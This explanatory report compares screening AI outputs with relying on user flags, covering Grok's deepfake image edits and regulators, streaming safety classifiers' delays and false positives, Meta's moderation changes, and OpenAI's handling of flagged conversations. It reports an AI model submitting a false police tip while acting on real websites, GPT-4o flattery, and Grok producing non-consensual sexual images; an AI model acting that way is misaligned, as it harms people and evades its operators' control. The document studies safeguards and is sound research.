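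Many of the requests were for small changes, such as opening a shirt or making a dress transparent. A filter for forbidden words in the prompt would miss these, and a filter for nudity in the result would miss some of them. Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms check each edit before posting it, looking at the original photo, the request and the result together. Anthropic's exchange classifier does the same for text. The researchers also want better ways for victims to report images, since an earlier audit found X's process ineffective.

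### How regulators responded

In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that xAI and X Corp. had broken the law and that Grok's image tool had launched without adequate safeguards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). He recommended suspending the tool until the safeguards were in place. The companies made some changes but refused to suspend it, and Dufresne had no power to force them to. He said they were still not complying with the law.

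Ofcom, the UK regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom then planned a behavioural audit for February and March, using its own accounts to test Grok on X. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

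The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X met the targets it agreed with Ofcom for faster review of reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. Faster reviews would also reduce how long a fake nude stays online, but they would not stop Grok from posting it. The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still generated sexualised images when users explicitly said that the people in them had not consented.

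The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle, who has studied X's reports under the Act, argues that the company should have foreseen the problem. Very large platforms must assess their services' risks every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

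These delays weaken Shavell's argument that the prospect of paying for harm makes people careful beforehand. xAI could keep offering its image editor for most of a year while regulators gathered evidence. The effect of the EU's new ban on nudification tools will also depend on how quickly authorities enforce it.

### Harm on first reading

For some outputs, the number of views hardly matters. Someone who gets working instructions for a weapon can copy them immediately, so *d* is close to 1 however quickly the operator deletes the output.

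Removing dangerous instructions is more useful when they are on a public page than in a private chat, which has no larger audience. Suppose 1 viewer in 10,000 would try to use them. Taking the page down after 1,000 views instead of 20,000 reduces the expected number of such viewers from 2 to 0.1.

An operator that reviews conversations may still catch someone preparing an attack, because the preparation takes months. Closing the account or warning the police could then prevent the attack, even though deleting the AI's answer would not.

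Advice that people follow immediately leaves no time to answer a flag before the harm is done. If a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine for a feverish child, the parent may give it within minutes. A correction the next morning comes too late, even if the operator could tell within an hour that the answer was wrong.

### Actions that nobody notices

When an AI system acts on its own, a mistake can take much longer to discover than to correct. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. That October, Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. These actions occurred during tests and internal work, and some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

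The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. A rule requiring Anthropic to act within 48 hours of a complaint would not have helped while nobody knew there was anything to complain about. Police also receive false tips from people, so an officer who recognises a false tip has no particular reason to suspect an AI system or to know which company to contact.

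If a detective had followed up the tip on the first day, correcting the record two months later could not have undone the wasted work or any distress to the people involved. To prevent a recurrence, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A less drastic check would hold any form addressed to a public authority until a person approved it. Such forms are a small part of what most assistants do, so the delay would affect few users.

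### Errors that people rely on later

Many mistakes do no harm until somebody acts on them, so whether a correction comes in time depends on how long people wait before acting. If, on Tuesday, a chatbot gives a user the wrong opening time for a museum they plan to visit on Saturday, a correction on Thursday prevents the wasted trip.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people the wrong figure for a tax form due in 30 days, and they file at an even rate over that period. The operator learns of the error from a flag and sends a correction after three days. By then, about 100 people have filed. If the correction reaches 80% of the other 900, it prevents 720 mistakes, or 72% of the total. Waiting until day 15 would reduce that to 40%.

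The correction has to reach the people who received the answer. Deleting the answer from their chat histories would not help someone who has already copied the figure, and it would remove the evidence that the chatbot was the source. An operator that keeps records of its chats has an advantage over a newspaper because it can search for the same error and write to the people affected. An operator cannot do this if the error takes a different form in every answer, or if it has deleted the chats to protect users' privacy.

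Some losses can still be recovered after people act. Someone who has already filed a tax return can usually amend it, and a traveller may be able to change a ticket. Fixing the mistake still takes time and sometimes money, so the operator cannot count the whole loss as undone.

A product's design also affects how much time there is to correct an error. An assistant that drafts an email for the user to send gives the user a chance to notice a wrong date. If it sends the email itself, the recipient may act on the date before anyone has checked it.

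## What screening costs in delay and wrongly blocked outputs

Holding an assistant's emails until they have been checked can stop harmful ones from reaching anyone. It also delays every harmless email, and the check sometimes blocks one that should have gone out. Both the delay and the wrongful blocks depend on how much text the operator checks at a time, which can be the whole answer, each sentence as the model finishes it, or each token.

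### The delay each method adds

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give formulas for the time an answer takes. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the answer, *M* the number of sentences, *v* the model's writing speed in tokens per second, and *D* the time one check takes. Writing the answer takes *N*/*v* seconds. If the operator checks the whole answer once, at the end, the total time is:

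*T* = *N*/*v* + *D*

If the model stops after every sentence and waits for the check, the total is:

*T* = *N*/*v* + *MD*

SentGuard, the system that Yu and colleagues built, lets the model write the next sentence out of the user's sight while a classifier checks the previous one. A check then causes a delay only if it takes longer than writing the next sentence, which takes (*N*/*M*)/*v* seconds. The check on the last sentence has nothing to overlap with, so it always adds *D*:

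*T* = *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1)Δ + *D*, where Δ = max(0, *D* − (*N*/*M*)/*v*)

In the paper's example, an answer has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check takes 36 milliseconds (ms). A single check at the end adds 36 ms, while pausing to check after every sentence adds 576 ms. Checking each sentence while the model writes the next one adds only 36 ms at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because even at 160 a sentence takes 62.5 ms to write, longer than the check. Above about 278 tokens a second, the model writes sentences faster than they can be checked, so the delay grows. At 320, the calculated delay is about 107 ms, still less than a fifth of the delay from pausing.

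Yu and colleagues simulated these delays by replaying finished answers, and the formulas leave out network delays and queues for a busy classifier. Their "sentences" are also short, about ten tokens each, because the software splits the text at commas as well as full stops.

### Waiting for the first word

The delay that screening adds is a poor predictor of what a reader notices. The table shows the same example for a model that writes 40 tokens a second.

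| Method | Added delay | Wait for the first word | Wait for the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0.03 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Whole answer | 36 ms | 4.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Each sentence, with pauses | 576 ms | 0.3 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Each sentence, overlapping | 36 ms | 0.3 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

Checking the whole answer and checking overlapping sentences each add 36 ms, but the reader waits about 14 times as long for the first word if the operator holds the whole answer. If the answer is ten times as long, that wait grows to 40 seconds, while the wait for a checked sentence stays at 0.3 seconds.

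The pauses matter less to a reader than the 576 ms figure suggests. They slow the model from 40 tokens a second to 35, but someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in only four words a second, so the text still stays well ahead of the reader. A program that needs the complete answer gains nothing from receiving the first sentence early, so a single check at the end works as well for it as any other arrangement. The same is true of a picture, which the user normally sees only when it is finished. Speech is harder to divide for checking because harmful content can unfold in audio without clear sentence boundaries, as Yu and colleagues point out.

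Checking every token lets the first word appear even sooner. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed seven versions of a classifier called StreamGuard on H100s, Nvidia chips widely used to run AI models. One check took 2.4 to 9.5 ms. The smaller of two Llama 3 models took 9.8 ms to write a token and the larger 99.2 ms, so every version of StreamGuard could finish its check before the next token was ready.

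However, frequent checks take more computing. The largest version of StreamGuard would be busy about 97% of the time when guarding the smaller Llama model, which would nearly double the hardware needed. It would be busy less than 10% of the time when guarding the larger model. Anthropic's probe avoids most of this extra computing.

For text that people read as it appears, delay is therefore a weak reason to rely on flags instead of screening. The mistakes that screens make are a stronger reason.

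### How early the checks catch harm

Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard on five sets of answers. BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF come from research on training safer models, and WildGuardTest comes from work on moderation tools. XSTest is designed to check whether a classifier is too strict. The researchers made the fifth set, StreamSafe. Its test portion has 683 safe conversations and 517 unsafe or uncertain ones, and includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answers.

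On average, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences. It also wrongly stopped 7.41% of safe answers, ranging from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

In 2025, Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, a classifier that checks answers token by token. It caught about half of harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. Its largest version wrongly stopped about 2.3% of safe answers. The researchers tested it on part of their own dataset, in which 44% of answers are harmful. They did not measure delay.

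StreamGuard is trained to predict how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. If a model has written only the opening words of a set of bomb-making instructions, the text isn't dangerous yet, but most ways of finishing it would be. For each partial answer in the training data, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models write four continuations each. Another model scored all 16 for harm, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. In use, it stops an answer after two consecutive tokens score as unsafe.

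In a simulated streaming test, StreamGuard received finished answers one token at a time. Of 813 harmful answers, the largest version stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. In a separate set of safe answers whose wording resembles harmful requests, StreamGuard wrongly stopped 4.5%.

| System | Size of each check | Harmful answers caught early | Safe answers wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
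| SentGuard | Sentence or clause | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.41% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Token | More than 80% within the first 30% of tokens | 2.3% |
| StreamGuard | Token | 92.6% by the end of the sentence marked unsafe | 4.5% |

The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests and the definitions of "early" differ. For StreamGuard, "on time" means before the end of the sentence that the test's makers marked as unsafe. If the operator showed each token as soon as it passed, a user could read nearly all of that sentence before the answer stopped. An operator that checks every token therefore still has a reason to release text one full sentence at a time.

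### Whether partial answers cause more mistakes

Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. In their tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which works token by token, caught an average of 70% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly stopped 9.3% of safe ones. Their own classifier, SentGuard, which checks sentences, did better on both measures. But checking tokens does not have to produce more mistakes than checking sentences. On the safe answers in XSTest, SentGuard's false-positive rate was 4.62%, almost the same as the 4.5% that Kavumba and colleagues found for StreamGuard on similar responses.

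The training seems to matter more. Li and colleagues tested a classifier trained on complete answers by running it on partial ones. Even at its best settings, it wrongly stopped about 37% of safe answers. Their own monitor, built on the same underlying model but trained to judge unfinished text, wrongly stopped 2.3%. Yu and colleagues ran four classifiers designed for complete answers on the partial answers in StreamSafe, and these wrongly stopped between 27% and 59% of the safe ones. An operator that just runs an existing classifier more often may therefore block a great deal of harmless text.

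With suitable training, a monitor can lose little accuracy by not seeing the whole answer. In a mid-sized version of Li and colleagues' experiment, a classifier that read complete answers wrongly blocked 1.9% of safe ones, compared with 2.1% for the token-by-token monitor.

Operators can still block fewer harmless answers by letting more harmful ones through, or the reverse. Li and colleagues varied *k*, the number of harmful tokens needed to stop an answer. As they raised it, the share of harmful answers their monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%, but the share of its stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%. Given the proportion of harmful answers in the set, this implies that the false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers stopped, fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%.

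Kavumba and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they changed StreamGuard's training target. When the target was the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, StreamGuard missed 3.8% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 6.8% of safe ones. With the mildest as the target, it missed 8.6% and wrongly stopped 4.1%.

### Wrong blocks in ordinary traffic

In the earlier example, 100 of a million outputs were harmful and the screen caught 90 of them. That example used a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which is close to the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest screen. The table shows how many acceptable outputs the screen would block at that rate and at the rates found in these tests.

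| False-positive rate | Acceptable outputs blocked | Wrong blocks for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 6 |
| 2.3% | 23,000 | 256 |
| 4.5% | 45,000 | 500 |
| 7.41% | 74,000 | 823 |

Someone who gets 20 answers a day would lose about three every two days at a rate of 7.41%, and one every 100 days at 0.05%. Even if it caused no delay, a screen with the higher rate would meet the earlier condition for being worth running only if each harmful output did more damage than the loss of about 820 acceptable answers.

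Stopping harmful answers early saves some computing, but not enough to change this result. SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the test set. For 90 harmful answers, that is at most about 41,000 tokens, compared with 160 million tokens in a million answers of 160 tokens each.

An operator can tolerate a high rate of wrongly stopped outputs by sending everything the screen stops to a second, more accurate check, as Anthropic does with the exchanges its probe picks out. If the second check cleared 99% of the 74,000 acceptable outputs, only about 740 would be wrongly blocked. Human reviewers could not easily replace the second check, because at 30 seconds per stopped output they would need about 618 hours for each million outputs screened.

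### Why test results differ from live traffic

SentGuard would probably stop fewer than 7.41% of ordinary conversations. Researchers deliberately choose difficult test cases because easy ones, such as recipes and holiday plans, would reveal little about a classifier. In Li and colleagues' collection, more than a third of the safe answers respond to harmful prompts. Many of these answers discuss a dangerous subject in order to refuse or warn, which makes them easy to mistake for harmful ones.

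Researchers also tend to choose settings that suit their test sets. Li and colleagues chose the *k* and the score threshold for harmful tokens that gave the best balance of errors on data that was 44% harmful. An operator whose traffic is 0.01% harmful would normally require much stronger evidence before stopping an answer, and so would miss more harmful ones. SentGuard can label a partial answer "uncertain", and Yu and colleagues mainly counted that label as a decision to stop, but an operator could let uncertain answers continue.

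The refusal rate also depends on the range of subjects a screen forbids. SentGuard screens for eight kinds of harm, including insults, sexual content and copyright violations. The Anthropic screen with the 0.05% refusal rate covers a few kinds of weapon, which most people never ask about.

Safe answers could be wrongly stopped more often in live use than in the tests if live answers are longer. Yu and colleagues count a safe answer as wrongly stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, so a longer answer has more chances to be stopped by mistake. If errors were independent, a rate of 7.41% over 16 checks would mean an error rate of about 0.5% per check, and a safe answer with 160 checks would have a 54% chance of being cut off. The real figure is probably lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text and will often give the same result.

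Tests can also miss problems with particular languages. In a post on Microsoft's support site, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a customer complained that the filter blocked completely inoffensive phrases, much more often in French than in English. One complaint cannot establish a pattern, but an operator with French-speaking users would be unwise to rely on English test results.

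### The settings that developers can choose

Companies that rent out AI models leave many of these choices to the developers who build products on them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. For models in its catalogue, Microsoft by default blocks text graded medium or above and images graded low or above.

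Developers can change these thresholds or have the filter label an output without blocking it. They can also change the settings for a single request, so one product could use looser rules for fiction than for customer service. Microsoft allows only approved customers to remove some of the controls. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, an unofficial guide, suggests that insurers use the lowest level of blocking to reduce false positives. Insurance claims routinely describe injuries and deaths, which a stricter filter could wrongly block.

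Another setting checks whether an answer agrees with documents the developer supplies, such as a company's returns policy. Operators can use it to screen for some factual errors, but not for errors in the documents themselves.

Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add about 50 to 100 ms at each point where they check. It supports four such points, so using all of them one after another would add about 200 to 400 ms. It advises services with heavy traffic to start with only the essential controls and monitor the delay.

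The asynchronous mode avoids this wait, but Microsoft's warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens, after the offending passage. The 160-token answer in Yu and colleagues' example would be about 640 characters long, so a user could read all of it before the warning arrived. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter stops the answer after about 990 characters have been sent.

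Developers also give up some legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but the promise might not cover material that the asynchronous filter identifies only after release. AWS's asynchronous mode is less accurate than its default mode and cannot mask sensitive information.

Other software lets developers choose how much text to hold. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* documents a tool that sits between an application and a model and sends text to AWS for checking. If a developer sets it to collect 50 tokens at a time, a model writing 40 tokens a second would fill the first batch in 1.25 seconds, and a 160-token answer would need four checks. With smaller batches, the tool would stop a bad answer sooner but run more checks. It checks only what users type unless a developer turns on output screening.

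Developers notice the delays. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, addresses complaints that text from Microsoft's service arrives slowly and in big chunks. One solution it lists, which came from users, is to switch to the asynchronous filter. The page describes the chunks as a fault, although they result from checking the text before release. A developer who switches without adding a way to remove text from the screen gets smoother output but loses most of the protection.

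### What a wrong block costs

Many wrong blocks delay a user only by the few seconds it takes to rephrase a question. Others cost money. Microsoft, for example, charges for the prompt and for any text the model wrote before the filter stopped it, even if the block was a mistake.

An answer that stops halfway can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent how much of a medicine to give a child, and the filter cuts the answer off before the sentence about which children should not take it. The parent might have been safer with no answer. Checking the whole answer before showing any of it avoids this problem, so an operator may prefer the longer wait for medical questions. An operator that checks sentence by sentence can at least tell the user that the answer is incomplete, or remove the part already on the screen.

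An average false-positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose toxicologists ask for 1,000 of the million outputs in the earlier example, and half of the 500 wrong blocks fall on them. They lose 25% of their answers, while everyone else loses about 0.025%. The operator's overall figures would look excellent even though the system would serve toxicologists badly. Anthropic similarly blocked security professionals' legitimate work on Fable 5 until they could prove who they were. Operators can find such groups by measuring false positives separately for each profession, subject and language, but to do this they need to know something about their users.

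Wrong blocks are a particular problem for AI systems that carry out long tasks. If a screen checks each step of a 200-step task, a false-positive rate of 0.05% gives about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the errors are independent. At 7.41%, at least one is almost certain. The delay hardly matters, since 200 checks of 100 ms add 20 seconds to a task that may take hours. But if a wrong block ends the task, the user may return to find that the assistant stopped at the third step. The operator can limit the damage by letting the system try another approach or ask the user, and by screening only the steps that could do serious harm, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

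## Whether harmful outputs get flagged and acted on

An operator that screens only its most dangerous outputs depends on people to flag any harmful ones among the rest. In the expected-loss rule, *r* is the chance that somebody flags a harmful output and the operator removes it. It combines *f*, the chance that somebody flags the output, and *a*, the chance that the operator then acts on the flag.

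*r* = *f* × *a*

If people flag half of the harmful outputs and the operator acts on half of those flags, *r*, the chance that a harmful output is both flagged and acted on, is only 0.25. More flags don't raise *r* if the operator ignores them. Most of the evidence on how often people flag harmful content and how often operators act on flags comes from social media. Meta's January 2025 change to how it enforces its rules on Facebook and Instagram is a very large test of both.

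### Meta's switch to user reports

Meta began to rely more on users' reports for less severe violations, but still searched automatically for illegal content and severe violations. It also kept hiding bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for a report.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, excluding its work against large spam attacks. To reduce mistakes, Meta turned off automated systems that made too many, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a reduction of more than 75%.

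Meta could halve its mistaken removals by removing half as much, without becoming any more accurate. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is therefore a better measure of accuracy. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's first published worldwide figures, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

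Meta's removals have therefore probably become more accurate, but the size of the improvement depends on whether precision started closer to 80% or 90%. Precision also doesn't count harmful posts that a company fails to remove, so a company that removed only the worst post on its site would score 100%.

### What happened to prevalence

Prevalence does reflect missed violations, because Meta estimates it by labelling a sample of content. Meta has repeatedly reported that prevalence stayed much the same for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table combines figures from several of Meta's reports, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

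| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First, 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for reviewers |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

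The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, from about 1 view in 1,500 to 1 in 500. Meta also reported an increase in the second quarter of 2025, which it attributed to its changes to reduce mistakes. The later rise to 0.19–0.20% is harder to interpret because newly trained reviewers may have labelled more of the same footage as a violation. Prevalence fell at the end of 2025 after Meta adjusted its automated search, so some material that software could find had evidently stayed up despite users' reports.

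Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose much less, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the increase, about one extra view in every 10,000, to a spike in sharing in March. Bullying rose again in the third quarter, which Meta attributed mainly to how reviewers labelled the samples.

Meta announced a further change to its measurements in March 2026, saying that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to help measure prevalence. The figures for 2024 and mid-2026 may therefore not be comparable. Meta could show how much the change affects the figures by relabelling an old sample with its current method and publishing both results.

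Better software may also weaken the reason Meta gave for relying on reports, because a company that can catch more violations while wrongly removing less has less to gain by waiting for users to report them. Views of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used large language models to find violations it had been missing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes systems that caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes.

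### Abuse of members of Congress

An average across Facebook can hide an increase in abuse against a small group. In *Safety Off*, published in June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) studied one such group, 100 members of the House of Representatives, 50 from each party. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at these members in the six months before and the six months after Meta's change, and used two OpenAI models to identify the abusive ones.

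The counts in the table come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) and Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). The rates adjust for the unequal sample sizes, with 2.2 million comments from before the change and 5.6 million from after it.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
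|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

Abusive comments more than tripled, but as a share of all comments they rose only from about 1.1% to 1.4%. At the old rate, 5.6 million comments would have included about 61,000 abusive ones, so the growth in comments accounts for about 37,000 of the 54,000 extra, or roughly two thirds. Ynetnews links that growth to Meta's decision to recommend political content more actively, which is separate from its decision to rely on reports.

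Politicians still have to face the extra abuse, whatever its share of the total, but the shares are a better test of moderation. The share of bullying stayed level, while the shares of threats and hate each rose by around 70%. Security Management lists violence and incitement among the areas where Meta scaled back its automated search, though few people would call a threat to kill somebody a mild violation. People who divide content by severity can misjudge which violations are serious.

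The higher shares may have causes other than waiting for reports. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech at about the same time, so it began to allow some comments it would previously have removed. A new president took office that month, and Meta's recommendations probably showed lawmakers' posts to readers who disliked them. Comments to the same politicians on a site that had not changed its rules would help separate these causes.

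The classification was also only about 79% accurate, according to Ynetnews. If this means that people agreed with 79% of the models' findings of abuse, about 16,000 of the 78,000 comments were not abusive. A steady error rate would not produce a rise by itself, but the models could have misjudged new commenters more often than old ones.

Meta questioned the findings and said that, by its own data, the prevalence of hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025. Both the findings and Meta's data could be right, since comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Meta has also disputed claims about antisemitic posts.

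Many of the comments that CCDH used as examples reportedly came down shortly before it published the study. The study period ended in July 2025, so those comments had probably been up for ten months or more. If Meta removed them for breaking its rules, neither user reports nor its own search had led it to do so sooner.

### What replaced the automated removals

CCDH also argues that users' reports did not make up for the automated removals Meta gave up. According to Ynetnews, automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the same two six-month periods, while "public reports of harmful content" rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

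The second pair of figures, which rises to 3.5 million, probably counts the items Meta acted on after a user reported them, not all the reports users sent. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the amount of content the company acted on and the share it found before anyone reported it. A researcher can calculate the number of reported items Meta acted on from those two figures, but the report does not give the total number of reports. People may have sent many more flags that Meta rejected, or hardly any more than before, so a researcher cannot use these figures to tell a low *f* from a low *a*.

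On this reading, Meta made 17.8 million fewer automated removals and 0.5 million more removals after reports, so flags replaced fewer than 3 in every 100 of the lost automated removals. Some of the lost removals were mistakes that Meta meant to avoid. If the top of Meta's estimate is right and 20% of the original 35 million were mistakes, avoiding all of them would account for 7 million of the drop. To replace the other 10.8 million, removals after reports would have had to rise from 3 million to 13.8 million, more than four times as many. The looser rules explain part of the gap, but Meta's published totals do not show how much.

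Abuse can also go unflagged because it drives away people who might have reported it. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey of 7,000 active users of Meta's services, mainly women and LGBTQ people. The campaign groups behind it concluded that the changes had led vulnerable users to censor themselves, though campaigners' surveys are weak evidence of how common this is.

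### The same kind of picture, reported in two ways

Experimenters can measure *a* directly by posting content themselves and reporting it. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 under X's policy on nudity shared without consent. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks.

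The researchers flagged every picture, so the whole difference came from how X responded, and it is far too large to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that X could have lost its legal protection by ignoring a valid copyright notice, while in 2024 no federal law set a deadline for platforms to remove intimate images. This supports Shavell's point that people take care when they expect to pay for harm.

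Many victims of deepfakes cannot use the faster route, a copyright complaint, because appearing in a picture does not give a person the copyright to it. The audit tested only X and used pictures of invented people, and X might respond differently to a real victim. Repeating the experiment would show whether the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule has made X respond faster.

### X's commitments to Ofcom

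X has also accepted deadlines for reviewing illegal hate and terrorist content that UK users report through a dedicated tool. In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) described evidence from expert organisations that such content was persisting on some of the largest social media sites. X promised the regulator that it would review the reported content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months, and assess at least 85% of it within 48 hours.

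X's first quarterly report, which Ofcom discussed in October, showed that the company had met these targets. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, an Italian account of the findings, adds that Ofcom will check the figures with its own tests. The regulator still doubts that X's tools for removing illegal content work well, because the same material seems to reappear on the site. It has also heard mixed accounts of whether X is keeping its promise to work with outside experts.

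The targets measure how soon X looks at a report, so a company could meet them by quickly rejecting everything. They also allow some long waits. If X reviewed 85% of reports in 10 hours, each of the others could take more than four days and the average would still be 24 hours. Ofcom would learn more from the share of valid reports that ended in removal, and from how often the same item came back. Hash matching could stop many pictures and videos from coming back, but a reworded insult would need a classifier or another flag.

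### Faster answers and shorter forms

Some services respond to flags much sooner. Jodel, an app for anonymous posts to people nearby, recorded about 7.1 million reports in the second half of 2025. Its user moderation system took action about 4.9 million times and resolved cases in about half an hour on average. About half of the reports concerned dating or sexual posts, which are easier to judge than a false accusation. Jodel's figures still show that a service with enough reviewers can answer millions of flags quickly.

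Operators can also raise *f* by making reporting easier. In November 2026, Meta agreed to let people in the EU report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). The agreement settled a case under the Digital Services Act and spared the company a fine. If a fifth of the remaining people gave up at each step, 64% would finish a two-step form, but only 26% would finish a six-step form.

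Most chatbots already have a thumbs-down button, so effort is probably not the main obstacle to flagging their outputs. Jodel's approach would be hard to copy in private chats, since few people would want strangers from the neighbourhood to read them.

### How often chatbot users flag answers

Meta published unusually detailed figures for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the American public in August 2022. A quarter of participants gave feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages. They flagged 0.11% of the messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

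These percentages amount to about 290 messages flagged as inappropriate and more than 6,000 flagged as nonsensical or off-topic. A team that read every flag would see about 21 complaints about quality for each one about offensive or harmful content. Meta could at least sort the complaints, because it asked BlenderBot 3 users why they flagged a message.

These rates cannot be applied to a current chatbot, because BlenderBot 3 made far more obvious mistakes and its users knew they were trying out a research demonstration. The rates also cover only what people chose to flag, so they do not show how many harmful messages went unreported. The largest chatbot companies do not appear to publish regular figures of this kind, so outsiders have no good estimate of *f* for the products that more than a billion people now use.

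Some evidence suggests that users approve of answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead the person to act against them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to exchanges with greater potential for such harm. An operator that relied on those ratings would miss the problem and might even mistake some of the riskiest conversations for its best. OpenAI's early tests with users similarly did not reveal GPT-4o's flattery.

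### Dangerous conversations that OpenAI noticed

An operator that searches conversations itself does not need users to flag them, but it still has to act on what it finds. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted them.

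OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The figures in the complaint come from one side of a legal dispute, but if they are right, the classifier worked and the failure lay in what the company had arranged to happen after a flag. A button for reporting bad answers would hardly have helped, because Raine was confiding in the chatbot.

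Following up every such signal would take a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a trained reviewer spent five minutes on each person, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 reviewers working 40 hours each. OpenAI has started with a smaller group, teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Under the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, trained staff review signs of acute distress in these accounts and can alert the parents.

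In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user who had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some of them wanted to tell the police. OpenAI's staff reviewed the conversations, and the company banned the user but decided that the conversations did not show the credible and imminent risk it required before contacting the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

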